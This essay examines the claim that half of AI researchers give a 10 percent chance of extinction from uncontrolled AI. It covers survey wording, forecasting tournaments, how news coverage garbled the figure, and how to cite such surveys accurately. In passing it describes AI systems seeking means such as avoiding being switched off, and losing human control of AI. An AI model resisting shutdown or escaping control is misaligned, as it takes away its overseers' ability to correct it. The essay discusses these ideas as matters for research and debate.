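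The contestants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.24 percent among the AI experts and 0.088 percent among the superforecasters. These medians come from five experts and sixteen superforecasters, too few to rely on. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters are a small social group who talk to one another, which would help them guess each other's answers without making them better at predicting the future.

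### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways and got very different answers. In 2023 the researchers put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance on full automation of labour by 2116. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both definitions, it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so slow-moving employers or unions can't explain the gap.

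An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the forecast dates for the two are about 70 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Before answering the question about all jobs, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to go. Perhaps thinking about specific jobs, such as surgeon, makes automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" does.

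Even the format of a question affected the answers. AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and asked others how likely something was within a given number of years, such as 20. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years.

Answers about extinction varied less across the four wordings in 2023, and Grace cites this agreement as evidence that the finding is robust. It is some evidence, setting aside the conjunction problem, but all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement can't rule out the effect that Karger's team found.

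### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone that its charts label "Millennium Prize", after seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. It required an AI to solve one problem from "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" without more human input. As with the other tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

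Grace and colleagues give no year for this milestone in their text, but they write that respondents expected AI to produce a bestselling novel 20 years earlier. Their chart of expected dates lists the milestone just after machines that can do every task, which would put even odds somewhat later than 2047. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven prize problems, arrived in November 2026. A strict judge would want to know how much human mathematicians had guided the work before counting the milestone as reached. Even so, the forecast the researchers made just three years earlier looks wrong by around two decades.

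The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

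The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their mistakes didn't all run the same way. AI researchers have also revised their dates in both directions. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016, researchers gave later dates in the later surveys. Then, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out in between, and it was sensible to revise a forecast after that, but researchers can't have held the 2022 date very firmly.

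### What errors about pace imply for risk

It is tempting to conclude that people who were too slow about mathematics must have been too low about extinction. That depends on the question. For the danger from a powerful future AI, the estimate has two parts:

P(disaster by some date) = P(such an AI exists by then) × P(disaster by then, if it does).

A mistake about pace mostly affects the first part, and it matters a great deal for a forecast with a deadline. After the tournament, some contestants answered a further question, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Based on the group's answers, a superforecaster who now expects such AI by 2070 has reason to multiply the old estimate by about four, which would still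 leave it far below 10 percent.

The control question had no deadline, so a respondent who was sure that advanced AI would come eventually had already set the first part to nearly 100 percent. Moving its arrival from 2047 to 2030 wouldn't change that number. It could raise the second part, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control these systems, or lower it, because faster progress might also bring AI that helps with safety research. A proof about prime numbers doesn't show which effect is larger.

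A good record of predicting the pace of AI progress doesn't identify whom to trust about risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each contestant's accuracy on the settled questions with their views on long-run dangers and found correlations close to zero. The forecasting errors justify wider margins around everyone's estimate, including the low ones, but they don't justify replacing 10 percent with 20 or 1.

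### Whether such numbers should inform policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. They consider three ways to get a probability. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases to count for extinction by AI. An engineer or physicist can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI would end humanity. The third way is personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

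Good forecasters have earned trust for their judgement on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this skill can't be checked on very rare events. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them happens. But if 1 percent had been correct, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the result is hardly evidence against the forecaster. It would take around 300 such forecasts for a clean record to become suspicious, and nobody has that many resolved forecasts about human extinction.

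They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that many researchers answering "10 percent" in a survey is not much of a reason. They would prefer policies that do some good across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

Grace replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the harms and benefits will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. She prefers trustworthy models, but where none exist, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She grants that the survey's forecasts are rough, and says they are often a better reason for urgent study than for acting on the exact figures.

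The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put 10 percent into a cost-benefit calculation and trust the result, because an answer that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction can justify almost anything. But declining to use a number doesn't make the risk zero, and a minister who ignores the survey because it is unreliable is in practice assuming a low number. Some policies don't depend on the figure. Making a company pay for the damage when its model leaks is sensible at 10 percent, at 0.1 percent and probably at zero. A worldwide ban on building more capable systems would give up so much that the case for it depends heavily on how large the danger is.

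In the tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed almost eightfold. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats to humanity.

Grace's second reply holds even if the respondents are poor forecasters. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity, and if that were true, the public could reasonably relax. The survey shows that it is false, provided the respondents answered sincerely.

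### What researchers worry about most

A much larger group of researchers seemed to give a very different answer in 2025. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". She sorted the answers by hand, and of the 3,718 in her table, 3.4 percent were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1).

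This 3 percent and Harris's 50 percent measure different things, so both could be right. Homeowners asked what worries them most about the house will probably mention the mortgage or the damp. Few will mention fire, though most would agree that a fire is possible, and they pay for insurance. In the same way, a researcher can put 10 percent on losing control of AI, be nearly certain that it will spread lies, and name the lies as their main worry. An open question also counts only what comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asked people specifically how likely extinction was.

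AI Impacts' data show that the two results are compatible. In 2023 it asked 1,345 of its participants how much concern various scenarios deserved. The top two were false information, which 86 percent called a substantial or extreme concern, and the manipulation of public opinion, at 79 percent. These participants were part of the same sample whose median estimates for extinction or something similar were 5 and 10 percent.

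The 3 percent for existential risk is also a narrow count. Karanam has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent) and for disempowerment (1.0 percent), both close to the subject of the control question. The three categories total about 8 percent, assuming no answer was placed in more than one, which is still a small minority. This supports Karanam's statement that most researchers were "not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios", and anyone who came away from Harris's talk believing that the profession was preoccupied with extinction would have been misled. But her title goes too far, because a person can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry.

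The London survey had a response rate of 4 percent, about a quarter of the AI Impacts survey's rate. Grace adds that the London team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires and doesn't appear to report trying to measure non-response bias. Her comments deserve some caution because she is comparing a rival survey with her own. But a critic who dismisses the 10 percent claim because too few people answered the AI Impacts survey can't consistently rely on the London one.

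Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is much smaller, with 111 AI experts, but it helps to explain why opinions differ. In it, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

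Field takes this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The result about familiarity matters more for the ten percent claim than the 78 percent does. If most experts haven't heard one of the central arguments for the danger, then many of the estimates AI Impacts collected, high and low, are probably first impressions.

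### The aeroplane

Harris asked his audience to imagine that half of an aeroplane's engineers saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. Aircraft engineers learn how aeroplanes fail by bending wings until they break, running engines for thousands of hours and studying every accident. Under certification rules, any failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If these engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 percent, they would have found something badly wrong with an existing aeroplane.

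The respondents to the control question were judging machines that nobody had designed or built, and they had no failure rates to go on. The disagreement among respondents shows this. Many respondents to the overall-impact question were split between no danger at all and a 10 percent chance of disaster. Engineers who had inspected the same aeroplane would be unlikely to disagree that much about its safety.

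Passengers can also stay home and lose little. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing whatever good it might do, and in 2022 the same respondents gave an extremely good outcome a higher average probability than an extremely bad one. A sick passenger flying to the only hospital that can treat them would accept a risk that a tourist wouldn't.

There is a good defence of the comparison, though. Harris was asking what people should do when the builders themselves have serious doubts, not teaching his audience how to estimate risk, and a lack of failure data is hardly a reason to board. A manufacturer has a test pilot fly a new aircraft before it carries passengers. Harris was similarly asking for slower release to the public while research continued.

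The plane comparison also holds for much smaller numbers. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260, and few people would board a plane with those odds either. The comparison fails only if the true figure is tiny. The chance of dying on a single commercial flight is around 1 in 10 million, so a passenger who believed the graduates' second answer, 1 in 30 million, would have no reason to stay off the plane.

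## How the claim was repeated, altered and checked

Most people who came across the ten percent claim in March 2023 did not hear it from Harris on stage. The survey result had appeared in The New York Times and on network television before the Center for Humane Technology first released a recording of the talk on 24 March. The first version the Times printed was one of the most accurate.

### Six versions in seven weeks

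Ezra Klein, a Times columnist, wrote that version on 12 March, three days after the talk. In *This Changes Everything*, Klein (2023) quoted the control question in full and added, "The median reply was 10 percent." He didn't say how many people had answered, and he called them "A.I. experts", though the group included students. A few lines later he asked who would work on a technology with a 10 percent chance of "wiping out humanity". That phrase leaves out disempowerment, but his readers had just seen the full question.

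Harris and Raskin appeared on NBC Nightly News ten days later. *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I* (Hummel, 2023) gives the day as Wednesday, which was 22 March. In *Video Link*, a transcript of the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, the anchor Lester Holt credits Raskin with pointing to a survey in which "nearly half" of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This figure comes from the question about AI's overall impact, on which 48 percent of 559 respondents gave 10 percent or more. NBC therefore used the better-supported figure, though it is unclear whether Raskin supplied it or the programme's staff found it. When Holt asked for his own view, Raskin replied "I don't know!" and then repeated the aeroplane analogy, rounding the share of engineers up to 50 percent.

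Two days after the broadcast, the Times ran *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a guest essay by Harris, Raskin and Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. They opened with the aeroplane analogy and gave their source as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of the respondents had put the risk of future AI causing human extinction at 10 percent or more, and added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in brackets. The bracketed phrase restored what Harris had left out on stage, but the rest of the passage introduced new mistakes.

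Harris was much less careful on Twitter. In the April thread promoting the video, he shared a picture of a crashed aeroplane to make the point that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt.

On 25 April the physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim twice in a TIME article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), linking to AI Impacts both times. He replaced the aeroplane with an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds. Later in the article he changed the wording to "half of all AI researchers". Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Techdirt lists among AI Impacts' past funders, so he had better reason than most to know what the survey had asked.

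| Version | "Median" | Disempowerment | Inability to control | Number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control question, 2022 | 10% | included | included | 162 |
| Harris's talk, 9 March | "50%" of researchers | dropped | kept | none given |
| Klein, 12 March | kept | kept | kept | none given |
| NBC, 22 March | "nearly half" | "extremely bad outcome" instead | dropped | none given |
| Harari and colleagues, 24 March | "half of those surveyed" | kept, in brackets | dropped | "over 700" |
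| Harris's Twitter thread, April | "50%" | dropped | dropped | none given |
| Tegmark, 25 April | "half" | dropped | dropped | none given |

Holt was describing a different question, which mentions neither disempowerment nor control, so NBC's two departures from the control question are not errors. Replacing "median" with "half" is also harmless. The serious losses are in the middle columns, and among those who reported the control question, only Klein avoided them.

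### What the Times essay joined together

Harari and colleagues presented the answer to the question about inability to control AI as the answer to something close to the general extinction question. They left out the inability to control AI and wrote only of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". AI Impacts had put the question about AI in general to 149 people, and their median answer was 5 percent, so at most 74 of them can have given 10 percent or more.

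The essay's sentence is defensible on logical grounds, because anyone who puts 10 percent on losing control of AI ought to put at least 10 percent on AI causes of every kind. But the essay said that respondents had "stated" this, and the people who were asked about AI in general gave lower answers. The error is smaller than the two medians suggest, because about half of the respondents to each question gave at least 10 percent when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023.

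They gave the wrong number of respondents for this figure. A reader told that half of more than 700 people had given this answer would picture at least 350 worried researchers, but the result came from about 81. If they had used NBC's figure from two days before, they could have cited 559 people, and the claim would have been nearly as dramatic.

The description of the respondents as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" is also wrong, and most critics missed it. AI Impacts chose people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, wherever they worked, and many were at universities. The phrase makes the comparison with people who built an aeroplane seem closer than it is, because it implies that the respondents were the people building the leading companies' systems.

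Other outlets then copied the essay's mistakes along with its figures. In South Africa, Stuff (2023) rounded the sample to "700 AI academics and researchers" and quoted the sentence about half of those surveyed, followed by the aeroplane comparison. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* worked from the talk and quoted Harris accurately in the text, but its headline omits the 10 percent and says only that half of researchers "Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct". That is easier to defend as fact, because anyone who gives extinction a probability above zero thinks AI *could* cause it, but many readers will still have taken it to mean that half the field expects extinction.

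### The fact-checks

Melanie Mitchell, who had corrected Senator Murphy's chemistry tweet in March, examined the claim in an April blog post and was not convinced by the survey. Her most effective point was that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher", as Weiss-Blatt quotes her in Techdirt. Nobody repeating the claim had mentioned this number, which readers need in order to judge the basis for "half of AI researchers". But the number can also mislead, because most of the survey's participants never saw the question.

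Weiss-Blatt went further and wrote, "It is a FALSE claim." She had gone through the anonymised answers herself, and she printed the wording of both extinction questions with the number of people who answered each. AI Impacts' own results page didn't include those numbers. She also asked what "disempowerment of the human species" meant and pointed out that the questions had no time limit.

But it is wrong to call the claim false. Half of the people who answered the question about control gave 10 percent or more, as did half in 2023. Harris overstated the result by leaving out disempowerment and by speaking for the whole field. A reader told only that the claim was false would probably conclude that researchers had said no such thing.

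Weiss-Blatt also made mistakes of the kind she was criticising. She wrote that the talk mentioned the claim three times, but the words she quoted about "over 700 top academics and researchers" come from the Times essay. In The Singju Post's transcript, the statistic Harris opened with doesn't include that number. Near the end, she described the disinformation as "half of all AI researchers believe…" that human extinction "is coming". None of the six versions makes that prediction. Her paraphrase turns a 10 percent chance into an expectation, which distorts the claim more than leaving out disempowerment does. She also wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey, although the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey.

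By the time Scientific American covered the subject in January 2024, AI Impacts had released the 2023 results, and the figure in the news was the 5 percent median. The magazine's headline was "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Beneath it was the weaker claim that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective", and the article supports only that claim. To show that the survey exaggerated the risks, the magazine would have needed a lower estimate based on a better sample or a better analysis of the danger, and it had no such estimate.

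In one of the fact-checks, Thomas Dietterich objected that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis" and that nobody had asked them to back up their numbers. This is the best criticism in any of the fact-checks, because more respondents or a higher response rate would not answer it. Dietterich wanted research money to go into assessing each risk and benefit properly. Tim van Erven added that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, so respondents had no common scenario to judge.

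### Replies and corrections

Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that the subject should "definitely have at least one survey". She responded more fully in her October 2025 methodology post, where she blamed most of the criticism on misunderstandings and accepted some responsibility because the 2022 write-up had been "terse". In response to the charge that the survey dwells on extinction, she pointed out that half of the 2023 participants were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example.

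Grace answers the complaint that only a handful of people were asked about extinction by arguing that responses to different versions of the question can be combined. Someone who gives at least a 5 percent chance to a narrow danger, such as loss of control, must, to be consistent, give at least 5 percent to the danger from AI in general. By this reasoning, at least 156 of the 311 people who answered either extinction question in 2022 were at 5 percent or more. The argument is good and roughly doubles the sample, but it supports Grace's own headline result, a median of at least 5 percent, which is half the figure Harris used.

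Weiss-Blatt called on the Times and TIME to publish corrections. The Times essay had none as of 30 April 2023, five weeks after it appeared. TIME last modified its copy of Tegmark's essay in August 2026, and both of his sentences remain uncorrected. The Center for Humane Technology doesn't appear to have issued a correction either, and neither Harris nor Raskin seems to have publicly answered the fact-checks.

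The Times had the clearest reason to issue a correction. "Over 700" is an ordinary factual error, the sort that newspapers correct every day, and the editors could have fixed it without taking a position on AI. Tegmark's "half of all AI researchers" is an unjustified generalisation, which opinion editors tend to let stand.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Weiss-Blatt also criticized the talk's sensationalism, an objection that would hold even if every number had been right. She wrote that it "distracts us from the actual issues of today and tomorrow", and listed deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity and a lack of transparency. Many people agreed with her. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes that line. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction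 a "smokescreen".

The charge is a rather odd criticism of this talk, because all four issues on Weiss-Blatt's list came up in it. Harris mentioned bias and transparency only in passing, but cloned voices, which are a kind of deepfake, and code that exploits security holes were among the main demonstrations. The charge fits Tegmark better, because his subject was superintelligence. He replied to it in advance, saying that he supported more work on bias, surveillance, job losses and the rest. He compared the distraction argument to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because doing so would draw attention away from climate change. The analogy assumes that the danger from superintelligence is real, which his critics dispute.

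Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the experiments, which had 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same writing style.

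Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences. An adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

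| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
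| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences run counter to the distraction charge, although only one of those six is large enough to rule out chance comfortably. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and disappeared when the team repeated the measurement with more people in June. The extinction headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

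This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that worry about extinction displaces people's other worries. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Unlike concern, Senate hearing days and newspaper front pages are limited, and the experiments measured neither. Reading five headlines once also cannot stand in for three years of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

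Another objection to extinction talk is that it fails as campaigning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that strategies built around existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. In tests of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, Harris would have done better to open with the Snapchat chatbot. But the paper is dated November 2025, and within a year a warning about extinction had reached more people than any earlier one.

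### After 2023: 5 percent, then names

The 10 percent figure appeared less often in headlines after AI Impacts published its 2023 survey. *Media*, a list on Grace's website, includes nine articles about that survey. Five of the headlines give a 5 percent chance or risk, although the control question's median was still 10 percent. All five mention humans going extinct or AI wiping out humanity, and none mentions disempowerment. New Scientist credited the figure to "scientists". Nature had wanted less talk of doomsday, but its newsletter, Nature Briefing, stated that "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity". Business Insider presented the same number as good news by putting "only" in front of it.

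Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the opposite mistake to the Times essay, which had paired the broader danger with the higher number. Gizmodo reported a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the control question's narrower wording with the general question's lower median.

Grace's list also shows how widely the 2022 survey spread. It includes a British government discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, an open letter calling for an international treaty, and articles in The Economist, Bloomberg and Politico. A 2025 entry from The Times of London is headlined "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". No question in any AI Impacts survey produced results that support that claim.

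In 2025 people who wanted to reassure the public could cite another result from the University College London survey that had asked researchers what worried them most. It found that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw about as much of each, and 9 percent saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, present the survey as a check on a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices". The result does not contradict the ten percent claim, because many researchers are both hopeful and worried. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

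By September 2026, few of the people giving such warnings were survey respondents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, and his post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside those of well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had said 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk as much as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 25 percent.

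People call such a number a p(doom), which Axios defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi use the term for the AI Impacts median, but it now mostly means one person's estimate. In 2026, these estimates serve the same purpose as the survey did in Harris's talk, which is to show an audience that the warning comes from people who know the technology.

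The outcome being estimated still varies between retellings. Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Axios gives Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the same range as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe". Treating these figures as estimates of the same event repeats the mistake that the phrase "humans go extinct" encouraged in 2023.

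Hubinger's estimate is in some ways better evidence than a survey answer, because it comes from a named person who works on the problem every day and it specifies an outcome and a deadline. But reporters pick such people because they have said something alarming, so we can't tell from four frightening estimates how many of their colleagues would give 1 percent. AI Impacts sent its invitations to a list drawn up by a public rule, which is the one advantage that even a survey with a 17 percent response rate has over a collection of quotations. Insiders also have interests. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some people took it for fear marketing, while others thought it was a disastrous gaffe.

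Axios also used the aeroplane comparison. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that there was a one-in-ten chance the *next generation* of aircraft would end in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. This is a fairer comparison than Harris's because it concerns machines that don't exist yet, as the control question did, and involves one named official instead of half the engineers.

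Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the response. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. By September, Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills, and politicians were quick to react. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

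Lichtenberg also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether a warning is true. In the spring of 2023, someone who had read Klein, watched NBC and then opened the Times and TIME might well have felt that four sources agreed, when all of them were citing the same survey.

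## How to cite an expert survey in a public warning

### Mutant statistics

The sociologist Joel Best calls a number that people garble while repeating it a "mutant statistic". His leading example comes from a student's dissertation proposal, which opened, "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics*, Best (2001) calculated that if one child had been shot in 1950, a billion would have been shot in 1980 and 35 trillion in 1995.

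The student had copied the sentence correctly from a journal article. The article's author had reworded a line from the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, which had written that the number of children killed by guns each year "has doubled since 1950". The rewording turned one doubling in 44 years into a doubling every year. Even the original claim was less dramatic than it sounded, because the American population grew by about 73 percent in the same period.

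The ten percent claim changed much less. "Half" and "10 percent" are both faithful to the survey's median, and Harris changed only the description around them, in two of the ways that Best describes.

The first mistake was to generalise from a sample to a whole population. *"Mutant Statistics," "Stats Wars," and Other Abuses of Descriptive Statistics* (Case, 2001), a review of Best's book, describes how people did this with a figure from Alfred Kinsey's 1948 report on sexual behaviour. Kinsey wrote that 10 percent of males were more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. He meant the males in his sample, and he had gone out of his way to interview gay men and ex-convicts. Other people applied the figure to everyone and dropped the three years. Harris likewise presented the people who answered a question as "AI researchers" in general, though AI Impacts' sample was far less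 lopsided than Kinsey's.

He also changed what the number measured by dropping disempowerment. That was much milder than what happened to an estimate by activists that 150,000 American women had anorexia. People began repeating this as the number who died of it each year, when the true figure was about 70 (Best's account, quoted in Dini (2003), *Beware of Statistics*). The headlines that turned a 10 percent chance into a prediction are closer to the anorexia case.

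In *Lies, Calculations and Constructions* (2005), Best blames many bad statistics on "sincere, albeit innumerate advocates" rather than assuming that the people who spread them are lying. He also accepts that advocates will pick the numbers that suit them, and thinks this can be honest if they make their choices clear. By that standard, Harris's fault was failing to disclose that he had used the highest of three medians and shortened the description of the outcome.

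### What to disclose

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, list twelve things that survey researchers should publish with their results. AAPOR lets a short report refer readers to a longer one for the details. The standards apply only to people who run surveys, but the list is a useful guide to what a speaker should try to keep when quoting one. The five items below are filled in for the 2023 survey's question about overall impact.

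| Item | Full answer | In a spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors from five AI conferences and one journal | "AI researchers who answered" |
| Sample size | 2,704 answers | Fits, but few listeners will remember it |
| Question wording | The definition of high-level machine intelligence and all five outcomes | A short paraphrase |
| Dates | October 2023 | "In 2023" |
| Sponsor | AI Impacts ran it, with money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Leave for the notes |

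The question's wording is the hardest item to fit and the most important to get right, because knowing the sample size won't help a listener who has misunderstood the question. The control question is 27 words long and takes about eleven seconds to read aloud. AAPOR also asks for any earlier text that might have influenced the answers, which for the 2022 extinction questions would include the passage by Stuart Russell. A speaker won't have time to include this, but a policy brief based on those questions should mention it.

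### Repairing the sentence

The first thing to repair in Harris's sentence is its description of the people:

> Half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI.

This costs a little force, because a listener may now wonder about the researchers who didn't answer. That is a fair thing to wonder. Next, the outcome:

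> Half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct, or permanently lose power over their own future, because we can't control AI.

This repair is the most expensive so far. The audience has to imagine two disasters instead of one, and the second is abstract.

Replacing "believe", which is too strong for a survey answer, costs almost nothing, and neither does adding the year. Adding the 162 respondents would cost a great deal, partly for a bad reason, because many listeners would assume that everyone else had refused to answer. It is better to switch to the 2023 survey, where 51 percent of 661 people gave at least 10 percent:

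> In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question said there was at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct, or permanently lose power over their own future, because we couldn't control AI.

That sentence is accurate and keeps the word "half", but "half" depends on one question, which produced the highest share of the four that AI Impacts asked in 2023. The lowest share was 38 percent, on the overall-impact question. That figure is based on about seventeen times as many answers as Harris's and has a sampling margin of just under two percentage points. The other three shares were all higher, so "more than a third" is accurate for all four questions.

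The switch has a price. "Half" shrinks to "more than a third", the reference to control disappears, and the sentence needs a condition about machines outdoing people at every task. A speaker whose whole subject is loss of control could reasonably keep the 51 percent and describe the question it came from. For a general warning, the lower figure is the safer choice. In a speech:

> In a 2023 survey, more than a third of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines ever outdo people at every task.

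This is 38 words, compared with 21 in Harris's sentence. "One in ten" would sound more natural than "10 percent", but the respondents answered in percentages, and the experiment by Karger and colleagues is a good reason not to convert their answers into odds.

A newspaper has room for the median, which is the less alarming figure, and for the response rate:

> In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 38 percent of 2,704 AI researchers put at least a 10 percent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 5 percent. About 15 percent of the researchers invited took part.

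A policy brief can include nearly everything:

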